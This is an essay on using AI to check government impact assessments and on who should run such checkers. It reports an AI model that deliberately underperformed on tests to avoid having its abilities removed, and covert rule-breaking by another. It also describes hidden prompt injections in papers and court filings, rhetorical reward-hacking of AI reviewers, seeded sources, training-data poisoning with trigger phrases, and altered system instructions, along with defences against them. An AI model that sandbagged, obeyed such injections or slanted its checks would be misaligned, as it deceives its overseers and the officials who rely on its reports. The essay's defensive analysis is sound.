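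A larger study, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, September 2026), tested whether two weaker forecasters could match a stronger one, using more than 1,000 questions in each comparison. In 11 of 16 groups of models, at least one pair matched or beat the group's best forecaster, but only 28% of all pairs did. The researchers found the successful pairs by checking every pair against the outcomes, which a government choosing in advance can't do.

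Success also depended on how the forecasts were combined. Peng and colleagues used past questions to set each model's weight. When the forecasts were simply averaged instead, only 6% of pairs succeeded. The researchers had at least 500 past questions in each group for setting the weights, far more than most departments could collect. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model brought little further improvement.

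Combining models does not always beat using the best one. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error fell by 6.6% compared with groups of identical models, but no mixture beat its best member. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a contest to predict which business ventures would succeed, in which every combination did worse than the best single model. Even adding the best human expert to that model made its ranking less accurate. These results show that a weak model can make a combination less accurate than a strong model alone, but combining can still be useful because nobody knows beforehand which model will be best.

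Giving each model different evidence may help more than changing the model. Xu and colleagues report a study in which models each given a different part of the evidence avoided herding and revised their views more substantially than models that all read the same material. They also report that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of identical ones, which is consistent with the failed debate between copies of the same model.

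For a government document, this suggests dividing the work by source. One model could work from the department's assessment, another from only the raw data, and a third from only the experience of other countries. A statistical model or a site inspection would be more independent still, because neither is based on commentary on the report.

### Official consensus on climate

Some official reports are partly meant to reach agreement among their authors. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, assesses research on climate change. More than 700 selected authors worked on its last full set of reports, and member governments approve the summaries for policymakers by consensus. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues argue in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* that the panel's two jobs are to describe the state of the science and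 to produce a description that governments accept as a basis for negotiation. AI might describe the science well but undermine the work of producing a description that governments accept.

The article explores this through four scenarios, presented as thought experiments, not predictions. In one, people come to trust AI more than human experts. Anyone can then use it to search the same research for studies that the panel left out. Groups with political aims can also produce "shadow versions", rival assessments of the same research, and readers can pick the one they like best. Governments use AI to see how far each summary departs from the full report. This would repeat the Delaware comparison of a press release with its report, but on thousands of pages and with much more at stake.

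An AI search for omissions from an IPCC report would be useful, because a reader can look up a missing study and decide whether it matters. A complete shadow assessment is harder to evaluate. Its agreement with the report is partly circular if the model was trained on earlier IPCC reports, and its disagreement may reflect a campaign group's aims if that group wrote the instructions. It also can't replace the approval of governments with opposing interests, which gives the official summary its standing in negotiations. That approval doesn't make the summary accurate, so a checker should still report where the summary understates or overstates the research.

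An AI assessment could also give a false impression of certainty. The working-paper version, *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), warns that presenting a single "correct" synthesis could close off policy options that people should be debating. But scientists from poorer countries may see a ban on AI as gatekeeping by richer countries, because AI translation and writing tools help them take part. If the public turns against AI, though, critics could use any sign that a report used it to discredit even careful work.

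Buck and colleagues raise the possibility that each team of authors could publish an AI-generated version of its chapter and explain where the team's judgement differs. They worry that this would be demanding and demoralising. The burden would be more manageable for a national impact assessment, which is far shorter. The explanations would also be more informative than a statement that AI had agreed with the assessment, because readers could examine each disagreement and the department's reasons for rejecting the AI's view.

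## Who could manipulate an AI checker, and what protects it?

The errors and biases described so far can arise unintentionally, but once an AI checker's findings matter, several groups have a reason to interfere with it. The department under review wants a clean report, and it writes the document being checked. A lobby group or foreign state may want a policy to look better or worse than it is, and outsiders write much of what the checker finds on the web. The government or company that runs the checker may want to protect an ally, and it writes the checker's instructions. The model might also mislead its users even if nobody has tampered with it.

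### The department: hidden instructions

A language model receives the auditor's instructions and the department's document as one stream of text. It has no fully reliable way to tell them apart, so it may follow instructions written into the document. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* revealed hidden instructions in 17 research papers, whose lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions, which software could read but people could not see, told AI tools to review the papers favourably. The journal Nature separately found 18 such papers, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also found 18 and sorted them by the wording of their prompts. Ten told the model to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and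 two to do both. The other three outlined the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

The outline is the most worrying version for official documents because the resulting review contains criticism, so a reader who saw a few complaints about formatting would assume that the checker had examined the document thoroughly.

These counts are minimums, since authors could remove the text before posting a public copy. Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a trap needs only a harmless instruction, and these instructions consistently favoured the author.

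The effect of hidden instructions varies a lot between models. In *SafeReview* (2026), they raised the average rating from 5.72 to 7.33, but the increase was 4.26 points for one Gemini model and only 0.31 for the most resistant system. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tried the attack on papers that had scored below 8, and with GPT-5.4 fewer than 2% of them rose to 8 or more. Lin found that the instructions had no effect when he explicitly asked for critical comments, as an auditor normally would.

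Brazilian courts are a closer parallel to government, because they are public bodies that use AI to read documents from people with a stake in the outcome. In May 2026, a labour court's AI system flagged a filing containing invisible text, which instructed any AI to respond superficially and not challenge the documents. The judge fined the two lawyers who had signed the filing about $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. The instruction could also have affected an AI tool used by the other side's lawyers. A department could similarly hide instructions that target a newspaper's AI checker but not the official auditor's.

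A public body may already have tried to manipulate an AI system. *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (Estado de Minas, 2026) reports that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice fined a municipality 10% of the value of a case in September because its attorney's appeal contained a hidden command. The article also promotes a company's detection tool, so the claim needs checking against the court's record.

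Finding a hidden command in a document does not show who put it there. The Brazilian bar suspended both lawyers in the labour case, then lifted one suspension after a technical check failed to confirm that she had touched the file, according to Centrum.cz's *Advokátky schovaly do soudního spisu tajný příkaz pro soudní AI*. Many more people work on an impact assessment, including consultants, and a hidden command can arrive in a borrowed template.

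The basic defence is to compare the text that software extracts from a file with the text visible on the page, and to remove anything that is not visible. The Superior Court of Justice (STJ, 2026) already uses its own systems to look for hidden instructions. People can find them too. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* describes a case in which someone working for a Connecticut court noticed odd white space in a filing. The Connecticut court does not use AI to process documents, and ChatGPT ignored the instructions when the reporters tested it.

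This comparison misses visible commands, such as a sentence deep in an annex, and may miss ones inside figures. The auditor therefore also has to tell the model to treat everything in the document as material to examine and never as an order. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, describe a test in which a warning of this general kind caught many hidden instructions but did worse once the attacker could adapt to it. *SafeReview* trained a reviewer against progressively stronger attacks, and this defence beat the others tested. But the researchers used the system that was already the most resistant, because it was the only fully open one, so the results may not carry over to weaker systems.

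Limiting what the model may do is a more reliable protection. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), guidance for judges in the state of Minas Gerais, tells them to use AI for narrow tasks such as extracting information, and never to let it weigh evidence. A hidden command to approve a document achieves little if the model's only job is to list figures and their page numbers. But the same guidance includes a sample warning that gives the AI too large a role. It tells the AI to draft an order imposing the maximum fine whenever it detects a hidden command, so a false alarm would produce a draft order fining someone who hid nothing.

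For most departments, hiding text in a document to manipulate an AI checker is not worth the risk. The document stays public, anyone can inspect it, and exposure would do more damage than a critical review.

### The department: persuasive writing and missing data

Writing to please the checker carries much less risk, because it breaks no rule and looks like ordinary editing. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) built a system that revises a research paper, submits it to an AI reviewer, reads the review and tries again, for up to eight rounds. The system could reframe the abstract, introduction and discussion, but not change the data, tables, equations or results. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of ten, and about three-quarters of the papers gained at least one point.

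Emphasising a paper's strengths worked reliably, but arguing against its weaknesses often backfired. The reviewers also sometimes treated a longer discussion of a limitation as a fix. A department could exploit this by adding a paragraph about uncertain take-up without changing the take-up estimate.

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found smaller effects in a larger experiment, which gave five AI reviewers 4,080 rewrites of 120 papers. Changing one aspect of the writing in a favourable direction raised the overall score by 0.16 on average. The most effective change, emphasising the paper's reported comparisons more, raised it by 0.29. Some reviewers scored the favourable versions lower than the originals, and using the reviewer's feedback did not consistently help.

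The two studies are compatible. Yang and colleagues combined many changes and kept a revision only if it scored higher, so their method collects the changes that work on a particular reviewer, perhaps along with some that scored well by chance. They also tested mostly older models. A department that submits an assessment once would probably gain little from clever phrasing. Unlimited private attempts are more dangerous, and the Regulatory Policy Committee worried about this with its proposed drafting tool.

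Automated polishing can also make a document worse. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), AI rewrites of 60 papers raised review scores more often than they lowered them, whichever model did the reviewing. When the rewrites changed a paper's substance, they mostly added invented material, such as interpretations the experiments did not support.

AI reviewers can also miss flawed reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Dycke and Gurevych, who made 391 edits that broke the support for a scientific claim and 540 that left the reasoning intact. The reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. An overall score can therefore mislead even if nobody has tried to inflate it.

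An auditor can reduce the problem by asking for specific findings with page references instead of a grade. *When AI reviews science* (2026) warns that AI reviewers give too much weight to conclusions and confident wording, so it also makes sense to have the model assess the annexes before it sees the executive summary. The auditor can also repeat the check on a plainly worded version of the text. An objection that appears only for the plain version suggests that the original wording obscured a problem, although the rewriting could also have introduced an error.

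Withholding data requires no skill with AI, as the Department for Transport showed when it gave the West Coast bidders a one-page table instead of its model. If an AI checker reports only the errors it finds, this tactic becomes more tempting, because a department that publishes less will appear to make fewer mistakes. The checker should therefore report the number of claims it could not verify as prominently as the number it found wrong. This puts pressure on the department to publish its data but cannot force it to.

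### Outsiders: seeded sources and poisoned training data

Outsiders can't edit an impact assessment, but they can supply material that a checker reads alongside it. The most direct route is a public consultation, where a trade association or campaign group can submit whatever it likes. There is evidence that people will try to manipulate AI systems when they have something to gain. Search Engine Journal mentions a study of 196,682 résumés in which roughly 1% contained hidden instructions. It also reports that Microsoft found 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to add themselves to the memory of people's AI assistants. If 1% of consultation responses also contained hidden instructions, a checker that read 5,000 responses would encounter about 50 that did.

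A foreign state with enough resources can publish so much on a subject that it affects what AI systems find. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories about a third of the time. In some questions, the testers assumed the story was true or asked the chatbot to write it up, which would tend to raise the figure.

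Alyukov and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a study for the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review that August. Of the answers they collected from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. These references mostly appeared when reputable outlets had written little on the question. The researchers concluded that the main problem was a shortage of good sources, and saw little sign that the network had "groomed" the models.

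Neither study tested the checking of official documents. The second explanation is more worrying there than the low percentages suggest, because official analysis includes many narrow questions that few people write about. A checker researching the cost of a sanction on one industrial metal might find only a handful of pages, and a motivated government could have written several of them. Many sites repeating one claim can also look like independent confirmation, as Curveball's many reports did before the Iraq war.

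Planted text can also affect a model through its training data, a method called data poisoning. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a chosen trigger phrase. The number needed was roughly the same for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that store what a model has learned), although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

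In one experiment, 250 documents in the training data were enough to make models produce gibberish. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. However, gibberish is easy to notice, and the experiment did not show that 250 documents could make a model slightly too lenient in checking one country's statistics, or that the result holds for the much larger models now in use. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

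The main defence against web pages planted to mislead the checker is a fixed list of sources. The checker searches only named statistical agencies, journals, court records and archives, and keeps a dated copy of every page it uses. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends technical systems that record where information came from.

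A fixed list of sources shuts out new evidence and small organisations, and a list made up mostly of official sources would push the checker back towards the official view. One compromise is to let the model search the open web for possible objections, but require support from a listed source, or a person's approval, before an objection enters the report. These measures don't undo poisoned training. An auditor can guard against that by comparing models from different developers, though those models may have trained on many of the same pages.

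### Whoever controls the checker

The government or supplier in charge of a checker can change its instructions, its sources or the questions it answers, and even small changes can make its report misleading. For example, the hypothetical flood barrier described earlier has a net benefit only at discount rates below about 4.3%. If a minister's office has the checker test only rates of 2%, 3% and 4%, it will accurately report that the barrier passed every test. The office could also drop the question about alternatives, or raise the confidence level a finding must reach to be included in the report.

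The clearest public examples of altered instructions come from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction for it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. That May, it began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an employee for the February instruction and an unauthorised modification for the May behaviour. It then began to publish Grok's instructions.

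Users caught the first change because Grok showed them its instructions, and the second because the answers were absurd. If someone told a government's checker to be less critical of the finance ministry's growth assumptions, there might be no such clue.

Interference by the controller is the hardest kind for outsiders to detect. They can search a document for hidden text and look up a suspicious website, but altered instructions leave no trace in either. Outsiders see only the report, and a short list of objections could mean that the document is sound, that the model is weak, or that nobody asked the right question. Models also vary from one run to the next, so a single strange omission is weak evidence of interference. And the controller can often give a respectable reason for keeping the settings secret, especially in intelligence work.

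Publishing the checker's configuration helps because others can see which questions the check included and run it themselves. The published record should include the exact model version, the instructions, the source list, the settings and every change made to them. But publication also lets the department practise getting its analysis past the checker. Secrecy offers only limited protection against this because, as Wang and colleagues point out, models share preferences and an attack developed on one can work on another.

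An auditor could get most of both benefits by publishing a coded fingerprint of the instructions before the assessment arrives and the instructions themselves afterwards, as the forecasting contest Foresight Arena does with predictions. A matching fingerprint would prove that nobody had rewritten the instructions in between, but not that the checker had used them. An outsider would have to rerun the check to establish that, which becomes impossible once the supplier withdraws or silently updates the model.

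Using models from several suppliers protects better against manipulation than against honest mistakes, which different models tend to share. If one company changes its own model to manipulate the results, that model's answers should differ from the others'. This protection disappears if one office writes the instructions for all the models, so it matters who runs the checker as well as who built it.

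### The model itself

A model can also mislead without outside interference. The coding agents that copied published results did this, though nothing suggests they had a hidden purpose. Some researchers worry about a more serious possibility, usually called scheming, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides this from them.

Lukas Finnveden, who writes about how AI could improve people's understanding of the world, has proposed a way to test whether people would notice an AI adviser misleading them. One team tries to make an adviser as misleading as possible while keeping the deception subtle. Other people then use it to make forecasts, and the researchers see whether they realise that something is wrong or come to believe terrible forecasts. The forecasts should be on questions that will be settled soon enough for the researchers to learn the answers.

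Finnveden argues that if the advice fools people, we should assume a scheming AI could mislead us about medium- and long-term forecasts. It could probably also mislead us on short-term questions in rare, high-stakes situations that it recognised. It might avoid being caught by giving bad advice only on important questions, since bad advice on everyday questions would soon expose it.

The same test would suit document checking. The misleading checker would pass over a few serious errors and give plausible reasons for accepting them, and the experiment would measure how many of these errors the reviewers caught. It would be only mildly reassuring if the reviewers did well, because people who know they are in an experiment are more suspicious than people at work, and a future model might deceive more skilfully than the team did.

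Most evidence about actual models comes from artificial tests. In December 2024, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had deliberately done badly on arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo reported that special training had cut the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which could explain part of the improvement. Newer models have replaced both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3. There is no known case of a model slanting a check of a government document for reasons of its own, but an error missed deliberately would look much like one missed by accident.

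### Spot checks by people

Human spot checks are the only defence that works without knowing who interfered. The guidance for judges in Minas Gerais relies on staff critically reading everything the AI writes. Reading the output can catch a false statement but not an objection that a manipulated checker has left out, so the reviewer also has to check a sample of the original document.

The size of the sample determines what kind of manipulation a reviewer can catch. Suppose a document contains 400 claims, and a reviewer picks 40 at random and recognises any error among them.

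| Errors the checker has been made to ignore | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 16 | 82% |

A random sample would probably expose a checker told to ignore most errors, but probably not one told to ignore a single figure. A careful manipulator would choose the figure the whole policy depends on. The reviewer should therefore always check the few assumptions that could reverse the conclusion, and use the random sample for everything else. Somebody other than the department or the checker's operator should draw the sample after the AI has finished, so that nobody knows in advance which claims are safe to distort.

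## Who should run an AI checker of government analysis?

Whoever runs an AI checker writes its instructions, chooses its sources and decides which findings to publish. The candidates are a unit inside the executive, a non-partisan public agency, the legislature and its parties, and outsiders such as journalists and researchers. The choice is hard because the bodies with the best access to data tend to be the least independent.

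### A unit inside the executive

A unit in the finance ministry or the prime minister's office could see the spreadsheets, the unpublished data and the early drafts. The inflation error in the West Coast franchise competition, for example, was visible only to people who had the model. The unit could also ask the analyst who built a model what a formula is for, and catch a mistake before a minister has announced the policy and has a reason to defend the number. For secret intelligence, an internal checker may be the only kind that can read the sources.

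Analysts may also be more willing to show a weak draft to a colleague than to a body that will publish the draft's faults. This matters because the best time to fix an assessment is while it is still a draft.

The drawback is that the unit reports to the people it checks. An AI checker could have given the Department for Transport's own reviewers better evidence about the franchise competition, but it would not have given them the power to stop it.

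Political leaders can also punish officials for unwelcome numbers. In August 2025, President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after the bureau published weak employment figures. An article from the Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, argued that her successor would have an incentive to avoid being disavowed and fired. It also predicted that the firing would make the 12 other federal statistical agencies seem less reliable. The risk depends on the country, since according to the article, a leader in Canada or the UK probably would not survive firing a chief statistician. But a government can influence an AI unit without firing anybody, for example by asking it to test a narrower range of assumptions.

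Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* similarly argues that AI laws that depend on the executive's cooperation are more brittle than ones that rely on distributed, independent oversight. An internal checker whose findings go only to the minister has the same weakness, because it stops working when the minister is the problem.

### Finnveden's non-partisan agency

Lukas Finnveden suggests a government agency that is non-partisan "in practice and not only in name". It would either use AI to inform government decisions or openly review whether other government AI systems that produce knowledge are truth-seeking. For example, it might make its own estimate of what a housing subsidy will cost, or discover that someone had told the housing ministry's AI system to leave out unfavourable studies.

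Finnveden's model is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress created to depend less on the president's budget office. He thinks CBO has been fairly successful, though he says he bases this only on its Wikipedia page and a survey of economists. In the survey, more than 30 economists agreed, and none disagreed, that CBO has issued credible forecasts of the effects of both parties' proposals, allowing for the legal limits on what it may assume. This is decent evidence that a public body can judge both parties' plans and keep the respect of specialists. The survey doesn't show whether politicians or voters trust CBO, or how accurate its forecasts were.

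The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes its own estimates, is a good model for an AI agency that would do the same. Congressional leaders appoint CBO's director, so the president can't fire the director over an unwelcome estimate. Congressional leaders could appoint an AI agency's director too.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a less suitable model for an agency that reviews other AI systems. Such an agency would need each ministry's instructions, source lists and records of use, and CBO has little experience of inspecting how other departments reached their conclusions. The Government Accountability Office is a closer model because it has rights of access to departments' records. If one agency both ran an AI checker and reviewed other AI systems, somebody else would have to review its checker.

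CBO also mostly estimates dollar amounts, which people can at least partly compare with what happened. An AI agency would often have to judge whether an assumption was defensible, which later events can't settle. CBO's economists can also explain and change their own methods, while an agency that rents a commercial model can't fully explain why the model produced an answer.

The analogy is weaker still outside the United States. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* notes that civil servants do more of the policy development in parliamentary systems, whereas Congress has to write the laws and has built support bodies to help. In parliamentary systems, the party or coalition that controls the legislature usually forms the government, so an agency that answers to the legislature's majority is not very independent of ministers. Requiring the opposition's consent to appoint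 the agency's head would make it more independent.

Legislatures can abolish their own advisers too. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the office closed.

Congress uses CBO's cost estimates to enforce its budget rules, so a bill's sponsors have a practical reason to care about them. An AI agency modelled on CBO would have much less influence if nobody had to answer its reports. Stephen Gibson's suggestion that departments explain themselves to a select committee after a red rating would be a modest way to give the agency's findings some force.

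Finnveden also argues that people are more willing to invest in a new way of finding the truth while they expect it to support what they already believe, and that they may oppose it once they learn that it contradicts them. This suggests creating the agency early, while the government and the opposition can both expect it to vindicate them. But he also tentatively suspects that AI forecasting services should develop outside government first, because working with governments involves more friction. A legislature could reconcile the two by settling the agency's powers early and letting it adopt tools after others have tried them.

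### Legislatures and opposition parties

Legislators have a stronger motive than civil servants to challenge ministers, but often lack the staff. Next Big Idea Club's *Democracy 2.0* presents a book on AI and democracy by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. It says that legislators short of staff have historically turned to lobbyists and interest groups for help drafting bills, and that an AI tool is increasingly just as easy to use. Such a tool could also help them question an official cost estimate without relying on a lobbyist's analysis.

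In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, a December 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders argue that legislative offices give up power if they use AI mainly to turn the wishes of party leaders or powerful interest groups into law, but gain power if they use it to develop and argue for their own positions and to take in the views of more of their constituents. They want AI to spread power rather than concentrate it.

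Who controls an AI checker's instructions can affect what it finds. A party's headquarters could give every member a checker instructed to defend the party's line. Two hundred members might then say they had examined the government's estimate, even though headquarters had decided what they would all find. A member who controlled the instructions could ask whether the estimate holds for their own district, even if headquarters might prefer not to know.

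Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, argue that AI will also help legislators control the executive by writing more detailed laws. They cite research finding that significant US legislation was 65% more complex under divided government than similar legislation under unified government. The reported explanation is that legislators who disagree with the executive want to leave it less discretion. The incentive to check official analysis probably varies in the same way. A majority from the president's party has little reason to want its checker to find many errors, so a checker that only the majority controls would be least useful when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

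This is a good reason for opposition parties to have their own systems. Finnveden argues that AI tools for forecasting and analysis should become widely available quickly, though developers may first need to separate them from dangerous abilities, such as explaining how to build weapons cheaply. If the tools become very powerful, he thinks it could be essential for governments, opposition parties and AI companies to get them at about the same time, so that each can check how the others use them.

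Who gets a better forecasting system first could affect a budget debate. If the finance ministry had a much better one a year before anyone else, it could see which of its promises were likely to fail, choose which forecasts to publish and prepare answers to the obvious objections. The opposition would have to argue from worse information and might not know which figures to question. If both sides had the system, the ministry would have to expect the opposition to find the weak promises too.

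But equal access to a model wouldn't give everyone the ministry's unpublished figures. Opposition parties also have no reason to report that an assessment is sound, so their checkers would produce selective criticism, and a model may exaggerate faults for a user who plainly wants them. Even so, their scrutiny is useful to everyone else. If an opposition party has a good checker and the department's full spreadsheet and still raises no serious objection, that is stronger evidence that the assessment is sound than a pass from the ministry's own system.

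A legislature could also use AI to track changes to its own bills. The Washington Times (2023) reported Sanders and Schneier's warning that lobbyists might use AI to write small changes that legislators would struggle to notice in a large bill. Such a change could make the official analysis outdated. For example, if a late amendment widened the definition of a household eligible for a subsidy, the published cost estimate would still be based on the old definition. A checker could compare each version of the bill with the assumptions behind the estimate and report any mismatch.

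### Advisers that argue with each other

Giving legislators an AI adviser creates a new problem, because the developer's values affect which facts the adviser emphasises. Špecián (2024), in *Machine Advisors*, proposes having several AI advisers argue against each other. He imagines an elected assembly of several hundred members that consults experts, debates and then votes. Language models could replace the experts, but only people would debate and vote.

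Špecián argues for the models mostly on practical grounds. Human experts are scarce, and they usually address the whole assembly through reports and hearings. They also have careers, colleagues and sometimes funders to consider. A model can answer any member at any time, explain technical terms in plain language, and draw on several disciplines at once. Since members could consult it separately, they might form their own views before their party settled on one. Debate would expose some of the bad advice, and he expects many of the remaining errors to cancel out in the vote.

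He worries less about invented facts than about advice that is accurate but selective. He proposes putting the same question to models with different training, having them criticise each other's answers, and giving members a dissenting opinion alongside the majority view. He takes the idea of dissenting opinions from the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who applied it to human expert committees. An automated system could eventually compare the models' answers and summarise both sides, although someone would have to decide how it weighs them.

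The method suits value judgements particularly well. In the flood barrier example, one adviser could defend a discount rate of 3% and another a rate of 7%, and each would have to say whose interests the other's rate neglects. The members would then choose the rate themselves, instead of receiving a single net benefit figure based on a rate already chosen for them.

Špecián's suggestion to use agreement between models to detect false statements is less convincing. He expects models to diverge when the information is unreliable, but different models often make the same mistakes. His argument about voting has a similar weakness, because if three hundred members consult the same model, they may all base their votes on the same mistake.

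A dissent avoids part of this problem, because members can check a specific objection even if only one model raises it. But a debate can favour the more persuasive argument over the better one. Špecián's proposal is conceptual, and he calls for experiments that compare human and AI advisers in simulated assemblies. To keep the question simple, he doesn't consider using human and AI advisers together, though an actual assembly would probably want both.

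### Checks from outside

Journalists, researchers and citizens don't need a minister's permission to check a published document, as the Delaware comparison showed. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published a series describing several tools that would help them. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces the series, which is meant to help people picture such tools and encourage developers to build them.

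Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes reliability tracking, which would show readers the track record of a public figure or organisation on a particular topic. The system would collect past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and compare them with sources and later events. A reader could learn, for example, that a transport ministry usually gets passenger numbers right but underestimates construction costs. Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, which a newspaper could afford if many readers used the result.

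For vague statements, Forethought suggests taking a weighted average of the scores for each plausible interpretation. For example, weighting the two readings of the "la-la land" remark about oil traders equally would give a Brier score of 0.73. This is fairer than letting the auditor pick one reading after seeing the outcome, though the auditor still chooses the weights.

Public bodies could protect their scores by making only safe statements or deleting old ones. To counter this, Forethought proposes also recording who makes interesting claims and who removes them. It expects people with poor ratings to attack the tool, set up rival ones or sue, and recommends a highly transparent method as the main defence.

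Forethought's *Design sketches* (February 2026) describes two further tools. One provides forecasts on demand. If a citizen asks "Will the housing plan work?", the system turns this into precise questions, such as whether builders will complete more than a certain number of homes by 2028. It then looks up how often similar plans succeeded, searches for recent information and gives probabilities. It should also explain how its questions differ from what the citizen meant, and warn when its forecasting record on the subject is weak. Forethought says a basic version is already feasible, but that past cases are often least useful for the most important questions.

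The other tool automates open-source analysis, which means drawing conclusions about events from public information. A reader could select a news item about a department raising its growth forecast a week before an election. The system might offer new data, a change of method and political pressure as possible explanations, with the evidence for each. It could easily make political pressure sound convincing without being able to show that it was the cause. Forethought acknowledges this risk of false confidence, and adds that widespread use of such tools would give organisations a reason to be more selective about what they reveal. A department might, for example, publish less of its working.

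Ozzie Gooen, who builds software for forecasting and decision analysis, is more optimistic about what AI can do with public information. He argues for "AI intellectuals", systems that would do the strategic analysis now done by consultants, think-tank researchers and commentators. The analysts his circle trusts most rely mainly on public sources, and he attributes their success to careful work, which he thinks software could learn to imitate. He expects early systems to be mediocre but useful, as driver-assistance features were long before cars could drive themselves, and he expects people to trust them more as their records improve.

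Gooen suggests testing such systems on forecasts, the consistency of their arguments, and whether they can predict what particular experts would conclude after thinking a question through. A system could pass the last test by repeating the expert consensus, which is a drawback for checking government. His point about public sources applies better to broad strategy than to a cost estimate, where the decisive number may be in an unpublished spreadsheet.

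He is less optimistic that anyone will listen. He thinks major decisions go badly more often because of conflicts of interest or ideological stubbornness than because of a lack of intelligence, and that somebody had often already recommended the right course. If he is right, adding another accurate outside adviser may change little, and requiring governments to respond to their checkers would help more than improving the checkers.

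### Comparing the candidates

| | Independence | Access to data | Expertise | Legitimacy | Power to get a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive unit | Low | Drafts, models and secret material | Strong on the subject | Weak among the government's opponents | Strong on drafts if ministers support it |
| Non-partisan agency | High if the law protects its head and budget | Whatever the law grants | Can hire specialists, but needs time | High if both sides accept it | Advisory, unless the rules require a reply |
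| Legislature and parties | High for the opposition, variable for the majority | Mostly what ministers or committees can obtain | Often thin | Elected, but partisan | Can question ministers and amend bills |
| Outsiders | High from ministers, though funders may have aims | Published material | Ranges from none to the best available | Depends on their record | Publicity |

No candidate does well in every column, but their strengths complement each other. An executive unit can correct drafts early, and its failures matter less if a separate agency later examines the same files. The agency can give its findings to legislators, who can make ministers answer in public. Outsiders can check whether the agency has become too lenient. If a country could afford only one new checker, the best choice would probably be a team inside an existing audit institution or budget office that answers to the legislature.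 The team would start with staff, a reputation and often rights of access, which a new agency would take years to acquire.

Access to confidential data is the hardest part to arrange for anyone outside the executive. One possible answer, from Forethought's series, is structured transparency, in which an oversight body has AI systems analyse an institution's internal records in a secure environment and report only inconsistencies with the institution's public statements. In the most ambitious version, no person outside the institution would see the full records, and the AI would check new ones as they arrived. That would probably need new legislation, and departments might resist it. It would also require a lot of trust in the software, because outsiders couldn't check the records for anything it had missed. Oversight bodies that already have access could try a simpler version first.

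### Capture and dependence on suppliers

A governing party could capture any single checker by appointing a loyal head, cutting its budget or narrowing the questions it can examine. Fixed terms and cross-party appointments make this harder, but a determined majority can often change the law. Several checkers under different control are better protection, because the party would have to capture all of them or explain why only the one it controls found nothing wrong.

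This protection is weaker if all the checkers depend on the same few companies. According to McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, the Trump administration reportedly plans to use Google's Gemini to draft transport regulations. If auditors, legislators and newspapers also used Gemini to check those regulations, these separate institutions would share one model's blind spots. Schneier and Sanders similarly fear that a large technology company's product could become dominant in courts.

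The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* argues that the law makes government AI opaque as much as the technology does, because it gives private companies a central role. A supplier may also have an interest in the result. For example, an AI company's model could be asked to check the estimated cost of a rule for AI companies, and even an unbiased answer would be hard to trust.

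A public checker can reduce its dependence by using a different supplier from the department, refusing contracts that keep its instructions secret, and running a second model on its own computers. Finnveden also suggests banning anyone from paying another company to make its AI more favourable to them. These measures make deliberate favouritism harder, but they don't remove errors shared by models from different companies. They also cost money, and Forethought warns that if better analysis requires ever more computing power, the richest users will gain the most. A treasury can outspend an opposition party or a local newspaper, so equal access might require public funding.

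### Weak challenges and lost trust

Cheap checking could also overwhelm officials with objections. Suppose 50 organisations check the 400-claim document from earlier, which has 380 sound claims, and each wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would flag a given sound claim is 1 − 0.9^50, or over 99%, so officials would have to defend almost every sound claim. If all 50 used the same model in the same way, they would mostly repeat the same 38 false alarms, and the repetition would look like widespread concern.

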